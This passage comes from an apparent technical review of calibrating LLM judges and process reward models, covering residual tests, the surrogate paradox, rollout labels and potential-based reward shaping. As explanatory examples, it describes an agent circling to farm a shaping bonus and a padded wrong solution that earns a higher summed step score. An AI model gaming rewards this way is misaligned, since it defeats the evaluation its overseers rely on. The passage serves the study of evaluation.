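The method requires P(y = 1 | X) to be the same in both settings, and every kind of case in the new setting must also occur in the old one. If the ward had no long records, no weighting could make up for their absence. The weights are usually unknown, and the standard way to estimate them is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier gives a case probability c of being new, the case's estimated weight is c/(1 − c), adjusted for the sizes of the two samples.

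Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this weighting on artificial and real shifts. On an artificial shift designed to make an unweighted calibrator fail, weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as good as using the true weights. When they moved calibrators between real tasks, such as from mathematics questions to programming, the Brier score was 0.362 with or without weighting. The classifier could usually tell the two tasks' questions apart perfectly, so no old cases resembled the new ones. After the researchers capped extreme weights, the remaining weights were almost equal, and the effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. This high value is not reassuring, because it only means that the weighting had no effect.

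Landesberg and Narayan had the same problem with a different kind of weight. They tried to estimate a new model's quality from an old model's outputs, weighting each output by how much more likely the new model was to write it. Each weight is a product over hundreds of tokens, and for one model the weights spanned 130 orders of magnitude. Smoothing them raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80% of the outputs, yet the estimates put pairs of models in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. This was partly because the token probabilities were inaccurate. Even an identical copy of the old model had an effective sample size of only 26%. The old model also seldom wrote the kind of text that the new models usually write. They recommend generating new outputs and judging those instead.

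### Why unlabelled cases cannot reveal a conditional shift

Afrin and Shihab prove that without some assumption about P(y = 1 | X), no method can guarantee calibration in a new setting from old labels and new unlabelled cases. The proof compares two worlds in which every new case looks the same and gets the same score, but 25% of the cases turn out well in one world and 75% in the other. The unlabelled data are identical in both worlds, so any method must return the same corrected score q in both. The distances from q to 0.25 and to 0.75 add up to at least 0.5, so the error is at least 0.25 in one of the worlds. More old labels or new unlabelled cases would not help, nor would a better method, but a few labels from the new setting would, because they would soon show whether the success rate is closer to 25% or 75%.

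A calibration can fail in a new setting even when the success rate is the same as in the old one, so comparing success rates is not enough to tell whether it carries over. Suppose a judge scores half the cases 0.25 and half 0.75 in both settings, and is perfectly calibrated in the old one. In the new setting, cases scored 0.25 succeed 75% of the time and cases scored 0.75 succeed 25% of the time. The success rate is 50% in both settings, but every score in the new one is off by 0.5.

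### Sixteen labels from the new domain

Afrin and Shihab also measured how often an imported calibrator does harm. Thirteen judges scored answers to questions from eight domains, including school mathematics, programming and summarisation, with 40 items per domain. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, and rated that answer's correctness from 0 to 1. For each ordered pair of domains, they fitted calibrators on 24 items from the old domain and tested them on 24 items from the new one. The new domain's other 16 items were available for fitting a local calibrator instead.

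The main experiment tested eight judges on 56 ordered pairs each, for 448 transfers. Adding five more judges and repeating the main experiment with a second model writing the answers brought the total to 1,176. The table covers the 448 main transfers. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which correction worsened the Brier score.

| Calibrator | Fitted on | Average Brier score | Harm rate |
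|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling | Old domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | Old domain | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | Old domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All domains except the new one | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 labels, new domain | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 labels, new domain | 0.243 | 9% |

The 9% and 34% harm rates that Afrin and Shihab's abstract contrasts come from different methods. Sixteen local labels cut the harm rate of Platt scaling from 34% to 12%, but cut that of temperature scaling only from 13% to 9%, a difference well within the margin of error. A local calibrator doesn't depend on the old domain, so its results rest on 64 combinations of judge and domain rather than 448 separate tests, and the 9% is six of those 64.

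Platt scaling probably transfers poorly because its shift term carries over the old domain's success rate. In a fifth of the fits, the slope was almost zero, so Platt scaling gave nearly every case the old success rate. If that rate was 90% and only 20% of answers in the new domain are correct, such a fit has a Brier score of about 0.65. Temperature scaling has no shift term, so it can only move scores towards or away from 0.5.

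The raw scores were so overconfident that temperature scaling may have helped mainly by flattening them. The best calibrator in the table had a Brier score of 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 for every case. Results with better judges support local labels more firmly. With four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, imported Platt scaling raised the Brier score from 0.299 to 0.317, while the local version lowered it to 0.181. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the imported version raised it from 0.232 to 0.284, and the local version lowered it to 0.180. Predicting each domain's own success rate for every case might still do as well as the local version, but Afrin and Shihab do not report that comparison.

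The difference in success rates between two domains only weakly predicted how much imported Platt scaling would change the Brier score. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and only 0.09 for the second answer-writing model. Computing the difference from labels also used for testing would have made the correlation appear to be 0.44. The judge's raw Brier score on the 16 local labels more reliably predicted how well the calibrated scores would do.

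They also derived a formal test from the fact that calibration error is at least as large as the gap between the average corrected score and the actual success rate. In simulations built from the real scores, the test almost never rejected a good calibrator, but it rejected no bad ones with 256 labels per domain and only 13% with 1,024. Sixteen labels are more useful for fitting a local calibrator than for running this test.

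With 24 test items, any single transfer can look harmful or helpful by chance, so only the averages deserve much weight. The averages were fairly stable, and local temperature scaling's harm rate never exceeded 16% across ten random splits of the items. The correctness labels were generated automatically, and for summarisation and one factual domain they were rough proxies for correctness.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

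Full relabelling for every new model is unnecessary if the old calibrator still works. Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation, reuses the calibrator but tests it on a small labelled sample from each new model.

Their calibrator has two stages. The first fits a smooth curve that predicts the true outcome from the judge's score and the response's length. The second ranks the cases by this prediction and fits an isotonic regression from rank to outcome. Because length enters the first stage, a long answer that the judge overrates can receive a lower corrected score than a short answer with the same raw score.

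For a new policy, the test uses the residual of each labelled case, which is the true outcome minus the corrected score. The average residual over all the policy's outputs is exactly the error in its estimated quality, so the calibrated average is right if and only if the mean residual is zero. Landesberg and Narayan suggest labelling 50 to 200 outputs per policy and running a t-test on the residuals, with a stricter threshold when testing several policies. If a policy fails, they recalibrate with labels from that policy or decline to report its average. (Adding the mean residual to the calibrated average would give the prediction-powered estimate, but they prefer recalibration because a single added number corrects only the average.)

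The experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The calibration labels came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's responses. The other four policies were a copy of that model, the same model with a reworded system prompt, the same model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user, and a larger Llama. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, with the same grading prompt, was the "oracle", or source of true outcomes. So the experiment shows how well a cheap model's scores can stand in for those of a model 16 times as expensive. If both models overrate confident answers, the residuals will not show that shared error.

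Calibration improved the ranking of the policies only modestly. Averaged over many sample sizes, the share of pairs in the right order rose from 90.9% with raw scores to 91.8% with isotonic regression alone and 94.4% with length included. Calibration improved the estimated averages much more. Their typical error fell from 8.3 points on a 100-point scale to between 2 and 3. The 95% intervals never contained the true value with raw scores, but after calibration they contained it about 95% of the time once they allowed for uncertainty in the calibrator.

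The copy, the larger model and the reworded prompt all passed the residual test. The misleading policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31, meaning its corrected scores were 0.31 too high on average. Landesberg and Narayan would therefore not report an average for it, although it was still correctly ranked last.

A second experiment, on 257 programming problems, used real outcomes, namely whether each program passed its unit tests. The calibration labels came from GPT-4o, whose programs passed 87.4% of the time, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. GPT-4o mini's own programs failed the residual test, with a mean of −0.065. They passed 80.9% of the time, so the residual equals the whole gap in pass rates between the two models. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure to the judge favouring its own work, but a judge that could not tell working programs from faulty ones would produce the same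 figure. On this task the judge's J, the share of working programs it approved minus the share of faulty ones it approved, was only 0.05.

The calibrator carried over to two other policies, both versions of GPT-4o with different prompts, whose pass rates were within 0.2 points of the original's. Its estimates for them had a typical error of 3.9 points with 49 labels and 3.3 with 97. Assuming that the new policies matched the original's measured pass rate would have worked nearly as well, with errors of about 4.7 and 3.4 points by the binomial formula.

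### Dividing a budget between judging and labelling

Landesberg and Narayan also derive a rule for how many outputs to judge and how many to label. With n judged outputs and m labels, the variance of the calibrated average is roughly

A/n + C/m,

where A reflects the variation between outputs and C the uncertainty in the calibrator. If a judge's score costs c and a label costs d, the total cost is cn + dm. At the best division, an extra pound buys the same reduction in variance whichever way one spends it, so A/(cn²) = C/(dm²). Rearranging gives

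m/n = √(c/d) × √(C/A).

In the Arena experiment, which used 1,000 judged outputs and 50 labels, about 90% of the variance came from the calibrator, so C/A is (0.9 × 50) / (0.1 × 1,000), or 0.45. A label cost 16 times as much as a score, so the best ratio of labels to judged outputs is √0.064 × √0.45, or 17%. The same money would pay for about 490 judged outputs and 83 labels, and the standard error would fall by about 14%. If a clinician's verdict cost 500 times as much as a judge's score, the best ratio would be 3%.

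The budget is best divided between calibration labels and judge scores when the calibrator's share of the variance equals the labels' share of the spending, which gives a quick check on an experiment. In the Arena example those shares were 90% and 44%, so the experiment had too few labels. When one calibrator serves P policies, the best ratio of labels to judge scores per policy grows by a factor of √P, because the policies share the labels but each needs its own judge scores.

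The rule minimises variance and assumes that the calibrator carries over. If it doesn't, more labels from the old model would reduce the variance of the estimate for the new one but not its bias. The labels for the residual tests are a separate expense. Landesberg and Narayan ranked all five policies with 99% accuracy for $4.05, against $55 for labelling everything. At their labelling prices, 50 to 200 test labels for each of the four new policies would add $0.44 to $1.76.

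### What a residual test can miss

A shift of 0.31 is easy to detect. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of their mean with 50 labels is 0.4/√50, or 0.057. The mean is then significant at the 5% level only if it is more than 0.11 from zero, so the test would not flag a measured bias of 0.1. The table gives the chance that the test detects a true bias of each size.

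| True bias | 50 labels | 200 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 42% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 42% | 94% | over 99% |
| 0.31 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

With the stricter threshold that Landesberg and Narayan used for four policies, the chance of detecting a bias of 0.1 with 50 labels falls to 23%. The hospital should therefore check whether the entire interval for the mean residual falls within the error it can accept. If it can tolerate an error of 5 points, it needs about 246 labels, even when the measured mean is zero.

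Fiedler found a real case in which a related check passed but the calibration did not carry over. Before using one set of error rates for two models, he compared the judge's J on each model's answers. In mathematics, the 95% interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges he tried, yet the shared error rates still produced the false lead of 6 to 9 points. He treats a failed check as a warning but does not take a pass as approval to share error rates.

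The mean residual can also be zero because errors cancel. If the calibrator overrates long summaries by 0.2 and underrates short ones by 0.2, and the new model writes equal numbers of each, the average is correct even though decisions about individual summaries are not. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing the residuals separately in each of ten score bands. With 50 labels, each band would have five, and its mean residual would have a standard error of 0.18.

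### The surrogate paradox

Doctors face the same problem when they judge a drug by a surrogate endpoint, a marker they can measure sooner than the outcome that matters to the patient. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so drugs that suppress these heartbeats seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose irregular heartbeats had already responded to a drug and randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Flecainide and encainide more than doubled the death rate, even though they had suppressed the irregular heartbeats. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

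*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the marker and a better marker goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen when a drug has a harmful effect that the marker does not capture. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the paradox can occur even when the marker and outcome are strongly correlated. Even proof that improving the marker causes better outcomes on average does not rule it out.

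The last point can hold even without any side effect, as an example from the hospital shows. Suppose the judge scores detailed summaries higher. Adding detail to a summary of a complicated record raises its chance of approval by 30 points, and adding it to a summary of a simple record lowers the chance by 10. With equal numbers of each, detail raises the approval rate by 10 points on average. A new model adds detail to 60% of the simple summaries and drops it from 10% of the complicated ones. The share of detailed summaries rises by 25 points, so the judge's average score goes up. Approval falls by 6 points for simple records and by 3 for complicated ones, or 4.5 points overall.

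Researchers have found conditions that rule out the surrogate paradox, and *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes several that can be tested on data. It also describes work on what happens when the assumptions linking one study to another fail. Those assumptions matter here because a new model corresponds to the treatment, and the old calibration set contains none of its outputs.

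Labels from the new model measure its effect on the true outcome directly. In the example, a calibrator that had learned the average benefit of detail would predict that approval rises by 2.5 points. Approval actually falls by 4.5 points, so the mean residual is −0.07. If the residuals again have a standard deviation of 0.4, a test would detect this difference about a quarter of the time with 50 labels and about 70% of the time with 200.

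## Step scores as estimates of eventual success

A PRM scores unfinished solutions, which have no final answer to check. One way to give such a score a testable meaning is to treat it as a forecast. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define the success probability of a partial solution as

p = P(the model eventually reaches a correct answer | the question and the steps so far).

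The right score for a step depends on which model writes the remaining steps. For the £40 coat with 25% off and 10% tax on the reduced price, the first two steps might correctly give a discount of £10 and a reduced price of £30. A strong model would almost always reach the right total of £33 from there, so the right score might be 0.99. A weak model that often taxes the original price might reach £33 only 60% of the time, so the right score for the same steps would be 0.6.

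### Success and correctness

The PRMs in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) estimate whether a step is logically correct, which is different from estimating eventual success.

A step's correctness doesn't determine its success probability. Suppose the third step wrongly calculates the tax as £4. A model that habitually checks its work might notice the error and still reach £33 in 80% of its attempts, which gives the incorrect step a success probability of 0.8. Conversely, a model might start a hard proof with a correct step and have only a 2% chance of finishing it.

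A system deciding whether to continue or start again needs the success probability, while a student looking for where a solution went wrong needs a judgement of correctness. These two quantities differ most before the first step. Nothing is wrong yet, so a PRM that detects errors has no basis for a low score, even if the model almost never solves such questions.

### Turning final answers into step labels

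To label a step, developers have a model write several completions of the solution from that step, called rollouts, and use a program to compare each final answer with the known one. The share that match estimates the probability of success from that step. One known answer to a question can therefore supply labels for every step of every solution to it.

These labels are noisy. With K rollouts and a true success probability of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/K). For 8 rollouts and p = 0.5, that is 0.18, and halving it would take 32 rollouts.

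Some developers reduce the rollouts to a yes-or-no label, which marks a step as good if at least one rollout succeeds. A step with a success probability of 0.1 then has a 57% chance of being labeled good with 8 rollouts and a 97% chance with 32, so extra rollouts make these labels less informative about success. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) instead trains its PRM on the share of rollouts that succeed. That share is right on average, so its noise tends to cancel across many similar steps.

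*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares yes-or-no rollout labels with human judgements of whether each step was correct. Rollout labels from seven Qwen models matched the human judgements on 61% to 67% of steps. Larger models were no better. A general model with 32 billion parameters matched on 63% of steps, compared with 66% for a mathematical model with 1.5 billion.

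Xie and colleagues then used a language model to look for rollouts that reached the right answer only by explicitly correcting the step in question, and counted those as failures. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the checker, agreement rose to 67–69%. Training the PRM on the revised labels also made it better at picking the best of eight solutions, raising average accuracy on four benchmarks from 71.5% to 74.7%. A further stage, which replaced labels that strongly conflicted with the PRM's predictions, raised accuracy to 75.9%, about the same as a majority vote among the eight answers (75.8%).

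Xie and colleagues treat the influence of the sampling model as noise, because a step's correctness should not depend on which model continues from it. But a label used to estimate success should include that influence. If a model often corrects its own mistakes, counting the rollouts in which it does so as failures underestimates its probability of success.

### How many attempts to make

Best-of-n selection needs only the order of the scores, but deciding how large n should be needs probabilities. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. For a chance of at least C that one succeeds, the number required is

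N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, a score of 0.5 implies 7 attempts. If the true success rate is only 0.1, 7 attempts give a 52% chance, and reaching 99% would take 44. An overconfident PRM therefore leads to too few attempts on questions that are harder than their scores suggest.

A score that is correct on average can also lead to too few attempts. Suppose a score of 0.5 covers two equally common kinds of question, one with a success rate of 0.9 and the other with 0.1. The score is perfectly calibrated, but 7 attempts almost always solve the first kind and solve the second only 52% of the time, so about 76% of questions are solved overall. To avoid this, Park and colleagues use a low estimate in the formula, one that the true success rate will probably exceed.

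The formula also assumes that something can recognise the correct answer once it appears. With an imperfect PRM, accuracy will be lower than C.

### Calibrating a PRM on rollouts

Park and colleagues built a calibration set for each of six language models. Each model wrote eight solutions to each of 500 questions from the training part of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and then eight rollouts from every step. If each solution has 20 steps, this gives 80,000 labelled steps and 640,000 rollouts per model. But they all depend on the same 500 known answers, and steps from one question share its difficulty, so for judging the risk of overfitting, the set's effective size is closer to 500 than to 80,000.

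They then fine-tuned the PRM with a small number of trainable weights and a new output layer that predicts three quantiles of the success rate: 10%, 50% and 90%. For a quantile β, a predicted value r and a measured success rate s, the loss is

β × max(0, s − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − s).

The weighted quantile loss averages the losses at the three quantiles. At β = 0.1, overestimating adds nine times as much loss as underestimating by the same amount. Suppose the success rates of five similar steps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Predicting 0.5 for all of them gives an average loss of 0.12, while predicting 0.1 gives 0.04. At β = 0.5, overestimates and underestimates of the same size add equal loss, and the best prediction is the median, 0.5.

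Noise in the rollouts makes the low estimate more cautious than intended. Even if the true rate is known to be 0.5, eight rollouts produce two or fewer successes 14% of the time, so the 10% quantile of the measured rate is 0.25. The formula then calls for 17 attempts instead of 7. The extra attempts waste computation but do not reduce accuracy.

The table shows Brier scores for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the best small open PRMs, before and after calibration. The target is the success rate measured from rollouts. MATH500 contains 500 test problems from the same source as the calibration questions. The other 60 problems come from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of AIME, a harder American school competition. The "solved" columns give each model's accuracy with a single attempt. The last two models were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

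| Model | MATH500 solved | Raw | Calibrated | AIME solved | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.4% | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 0.205 | 0.121 | 2.7% | 0.227 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 69.7% | 0.154 | 0.127 | 9.3% | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.9% | 0.101 | 0.082 | 8.9% | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 67.3% | 0.161 | 0.089 | 7.8% | 0.385 | 0.078 |
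| R1 Qwen 7B | 75.6% | 0.148 | 0.083 | 14.1% | 0.414 | 0.069 |

Nearly all of the raw error on AIME came from overestimates. Park and colleagues say overestimation is worse for weaker models and harder problems. The MATH500 results fit this, but on AIME the raw error was largest for the two R1 models and smallest for the weakest Llama. Perhaps the PRM can spot mistakes more easily in a weak model's solutions than in fluent ones.

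Calibration reduced the error in every row, but the AIME results are less impressive when compared with a constant prediction. The six models solved 7% of the AIME problems on average, so predicting failure at every step would probably give an average Brier score of 0.07 or less, compared with 0.056 for the calibrated PRM. A few labelled AIME problems might have reduced the error as much as the whole MATH calibration set did, although the calibrator correctly lowered its estimates on problems unlike those it was fitted on.

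Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning all did worse than the fine-tuned PRM. They apply one curve to the raw score, so a 0.95 on an easy question and a 0.95 on an AIME problem get the same correction. They often worked well for a model such as Llama 3.2 1B on MATH500, where the PRM overrated nearly everything, but they usually failed on AIME. The fine-tuned PRM can also use the question and the position of the step, which may explain its whole advantage. The comparison does not show whether the quantile loss is better than fine-tuning with an ordinary squared error.

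Park and colleagues then used the scores to choose the number of attempts, up to 64, with a target of 99% and the 10% quantile. Before the first step, the raw PRM scored almost every MATH500 question so highly that the formula allowed only one attempt, whichever model was answering, so accuracy stayed at the single-attempt level. With the calibrated PRM, Llama 3.2 1B averaged 41 attempts per question and reached 46.2% accuracy, compared with 47.6% using all 64 attempts. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 15 attempts and reached 83.7%, compared with 85.4% using all 64.

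On AIME, using the calibrated scores led to 58 to 64 attempts, which saved few attempts compared with a fixed 64. Yet accuracy was 7 points higher than with a fixed 64 for Qwen2.5 7B and 9 points lower for R1 Qwen 7B. Differences this large in both directions, from nearly the same number of attempts, suggest that 60 problems are too few to compare the methods.

### Optimal transport

A model that predicts several quantiles separately can produce inconsistent results, such as a 60% quantile that is lower than its 50% quantile. It also cannot predict a quantile that its developers did not choose in advance. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) addresses both problems with optimal transport, a mathematical theory of turning one probability distribution into another while moving probability as short a distance as possible.

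For single numbers, the optimal map is the same quantile matching that Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen tested on judges' ratings. Ma and colleagues let the map depend on the PRM's hidden state, its internal representation of the question and steps, so each partial solution gets its own distribution of possible success rates. Their networks compute the map as the slope of a convex function. That slope never decreases, so the quantiles cannot cross.

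They also use the whole distribution to choose the number of attempts, N. They average 1 − (1 − p)^N over the possible values of p and take the smallest N for which the average reaches the target. In the earlier example, where p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, reaching a 99% target takes 38 attempts. Using the mean of 0.5 would give 7, and using the low value of 0.1 would give 44.

The table shows the Brier score on AIME, averaged over the same six language models from the results Ma and colleagues report for each.

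| PRM | Raw | Optimal transport | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Optimal transport helped most with the Qwen PRM but made Math-Shepherd's scores less accurate, because training on rollout labels had already made those scores rough estimates of success and the correction was learned from easier problems. The contrast also suggests that much of the Qwen PRM's "overestimation" comes from reading its judgements of whether a step is correct as forecasts of eventual success.

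The comparison gives optimal transport two advantages over quantile regression. Ma and colleagues used the mean of the predicted distribution for optimal transport but the median for quantile regression, and the mean gives the lowest expected Brier score. If five similar steps have success rates of 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, the median is 0 although the average success rate is 0.3. Their quantile regression also trained only a single linear layer on an unchanged PRM, which is simpler than Park and colleagues' fine-tuning. The two papers' Brier scores are not directly comparable, because they differ even before calibration (0.72 and 0.41 for R1 Qwen 7B on AIME).

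On MATH problems, optimal transport reduced the Qwen PRM's Brier score by an average of 44%, but the test included the questions used for fitting. On AIME problems, which were not used for fitting, even the best score was 0.20, much worse than the score of about 0.07 that always predicting failure would probably achieve.

The calibrated distributions were clearly more useful than raw scores for choosing the number of attempts. Raw scores led to nearly the same small number of attempts whatever the target. With optimal transport, raising the target increased both the number of attempts and the accuracy, and the strongest models came close to their best MATH500 accuracy with about a tenth of the maximum budget. The benefit of adapting to each question is harder to judge, because accuracy would also rise with more attempts if every question got the same number.

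### Tying step scores to the final answer in training

Developers can also build the link to the final answer into the PRM from the start. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to predict h(t), the probability that step t makes the solution unrecoverable, given that no earlier step did. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that a solution with T steps has no such error is

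S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

In their model, the product of 1 − h(t) over all steps is the probability that the final answer is right. If 1 − h(t) were 0.98, 0.97, 0.15 and 0.95 for the four steps of the faulty coat solution, that probability would be 0.14. Using the product removes the need to choose between the mean and the minimum of the step scores.

When the final answer is right, the training loss is −ln S(T). When it is wrong, the loss is −ln(1 − S(T)) plus the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the first error being at the labelled step. The final answer therefore affects all the step scores together.

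Zhang and colleagues compared this reward model with four others trained on the same data. One test used beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps those with the highest scores. With 100 samples, their model helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solve 63.0% of MATH500 problems, compared with 58.8% for the best alternative. The advantage was smaller in best-of-128 selection with another Qwen model, where the results were 56.6% and 55.8%.

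When Zhang and colleagues removed the labels for the position of the first error, leaving only final answers as supervision, best-of-128 accuracy fell to 38.2%, lower than the 47.0% from choosing among only eight. Restoring a tenth of the position labels raised best-of-128 accuracy to 47.6%. The position labels prevent the model from placing the error at the wrong step, which can happen even when the product of the step scores is right.

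The running product S(t) estimates whether the solution has already gone irreparably wrong. It leaves out mistakes still to come, so it has the same meaning as the success probability that Park and colleagues use only when the solution is finished. S(t) starts at 1 for every question, including those the model almost never solves, and can only fall. Using it in the sampling formula before the first step would therefore mean making a single attempt at every question.

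### False credit

A PRM gives false credit when it assigns a high score to a wrong step. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *OC-PRM*, argue that this harms best-of-n selection more than rejecting correct steps does. Suppose a PRM simply passes or fails whole solutions, and best-of-n picks at random among those that pass. With many samples, the chance that the chosen solution is right approaches the share of passing solutions that are right. If a share p of solutions are right, the false-pass rate is a and the false-fail rate is b, this limit is

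p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a).

If 30% of solutions are right and the PRM passes every right solution and half of the wrong ones, the limit on accuracy is 46%, however many samples the policy generates. If the PRM never passes a wrong solution, the limit is 100%, and rejecting some right solutions only increases the number of samples needed to reach it.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), by the same team, traces false credit partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of human-labelled steps, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of complete solutions are. A PRM trained on each step separately can do well by marking most steps as correct. On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgements, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B marked 69.3% of the wrong steps as correct.

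Their remedy trains the PRM on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution, using the Bradley–Terry formula, as ordinary reward models do. Existing labels supplied about 26,000 pairs. They raised the total to about 220,000 by taking later steps from the same solution and labelling them as wrong continuations of an earlier point. The false-pass rate fell to 47.1%, while the false-fail rate rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. A stricter threshold alone would also reduce false passes and increase false fails, but the retrained PRM had a better trade-off across thresholds.

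The increase in false fails does lasting harm when some wrong solutions still pass. If these step-level rates applied to whole solutions and 30% of solutions were right, the limit would rise from 37% to 44%, compared with 47% if the false-fail rate had stayed at 4.3%. Most PRMs give graded scores instead of a pass or fail, and the limit then depends on how often wrong solutions receive the very highest scores.

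This training also moves the scores further from success probabilities, because a later step that already contains the right answer may be a poor continuation even though it would make eventual success more likely. Like other scores learned from pairs, these would need a calibrator before anyone used them to choose the number of attempts.

Calibration on rollouts does not remove false credit either. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) used the PRM that Park and colleagues had calibrated. On one problem, a model assumed without justification that four variables were equal and reached a maximum of 3/4, when the right answer is about 0.81. Its fluent solution still had a combined step score of 0.736. Some of that score may be deserved, because the steps before a mistake can have a high probability of leading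 to a correct answer even if the solution ends up wrong.

### When the model is trained further

A calibration fitted to one model's rollouts applies only to that model. Further training changes the probability that the same question and steps lead to success, because the updated model would finish the solution differently. This is a conditional shift, so neither importance weighting nor more rollouts from the old model can correct it.

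If training raises the success rate from some point in a solution from 0.1 to 0.5, the old calibration leads to 44 attempts when 7 would be enough. Overestimating the success rate is more harmful. Training may make the model worse at some kinds of question, or lead it to write steps that the PRM overrates. A score of 0.5 could then correspond to a true rate of 0.1, and the 7 attempts would include a right answer only about half the time. Judging whether a step is correct avoids part of this problem, since £4 is the wrong tax whichever model continues the solution, but a PRM can still misjudge kinds of steps it has not seen before.

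Rezaei Ravari and colleagues kept the calibrated PRM frozen while they trained a policy with it. They used its score for a wrong solution only relative to the average score of other wrong solutions to the same question. This cancels any amount by which all those scores are too high or too low, including any shift that training introduces, but it does not correct their order. *RLAnything* (2026) updates the reward model along with the policy, using the current policy's outputs. It rewards each judgement of a step for agreeing with a broader measure of that step's quality.

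In mathematics, recalibrating for a new model needs no new human labels, because the model's new rollouts can be checked against the known answers. The hospital has no known answers, so a clinician would have to read every finished summary. Eight rollouts from each of five points in 100 draft summaries would produce 4,000 of them.

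## Dense rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Calibrating step scores takes many labels or rollouts, and the calibration goes out of date as the policy changes. An alternative is to add the scores to the reward in a form that cannot change which policy is best, even if the scores are wrong.

A plain bonus for each good step can change the best policy. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point and earned the bonus again on every lap.

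### Potential-based shaping

The slides present a result by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. They give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a language model, the state is the question plus the steps written so far, and the potential can be any score, such as a PRM's. The bonus for a step from state s to state s′ is

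F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that training gives to a reward that arrives one step later. (Without discounting, γ is 1.) Adding F to the true reward leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were, for any potential whatever, as long as the potential is zero once the episode has ended.

To prove this, take an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T. Its discounted bonuses add up to

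[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

Every potential except the first and the last is added once and subtracted once with the same power of γ, so the sum telescopes to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which is −Φ(s₀) because Φ(s_T) is zero. The policy does not choose the question it starts from, so the bonuses lower every policy's expected reward on that question by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. This also holds with a KL penalty, because the bonuses do not change the penalty.

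On the bicycle, the penalties for riding away from the goal would cancel the bonuses for approaching it, and a full circle would earn nothing without discounting. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without more knowledge of the task, any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy optimal, unless it only rescales the whole reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

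### A padded wrong answer

The problem of the discounted £40 coat shows how adding up step scores differs from adding up the changes between them. One solution gives the £10 discount, the £30 reduced price and the correct total of £33. Another starts with the same two steps, restates the reduced price three times, then calculates the tax on the original price and gets £34. Suppose a PRM scores the question alone at 0.5 and the steps as follows.

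| Step | Right solution, score | Difference | Padded solution, score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 (end) | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | | | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | | | 0.9 | 0 |
| 6 | | | 0.2 (end) | −0.9 |
| Sum | 2.6 | −0.5 | 4.6 | −0.5 |
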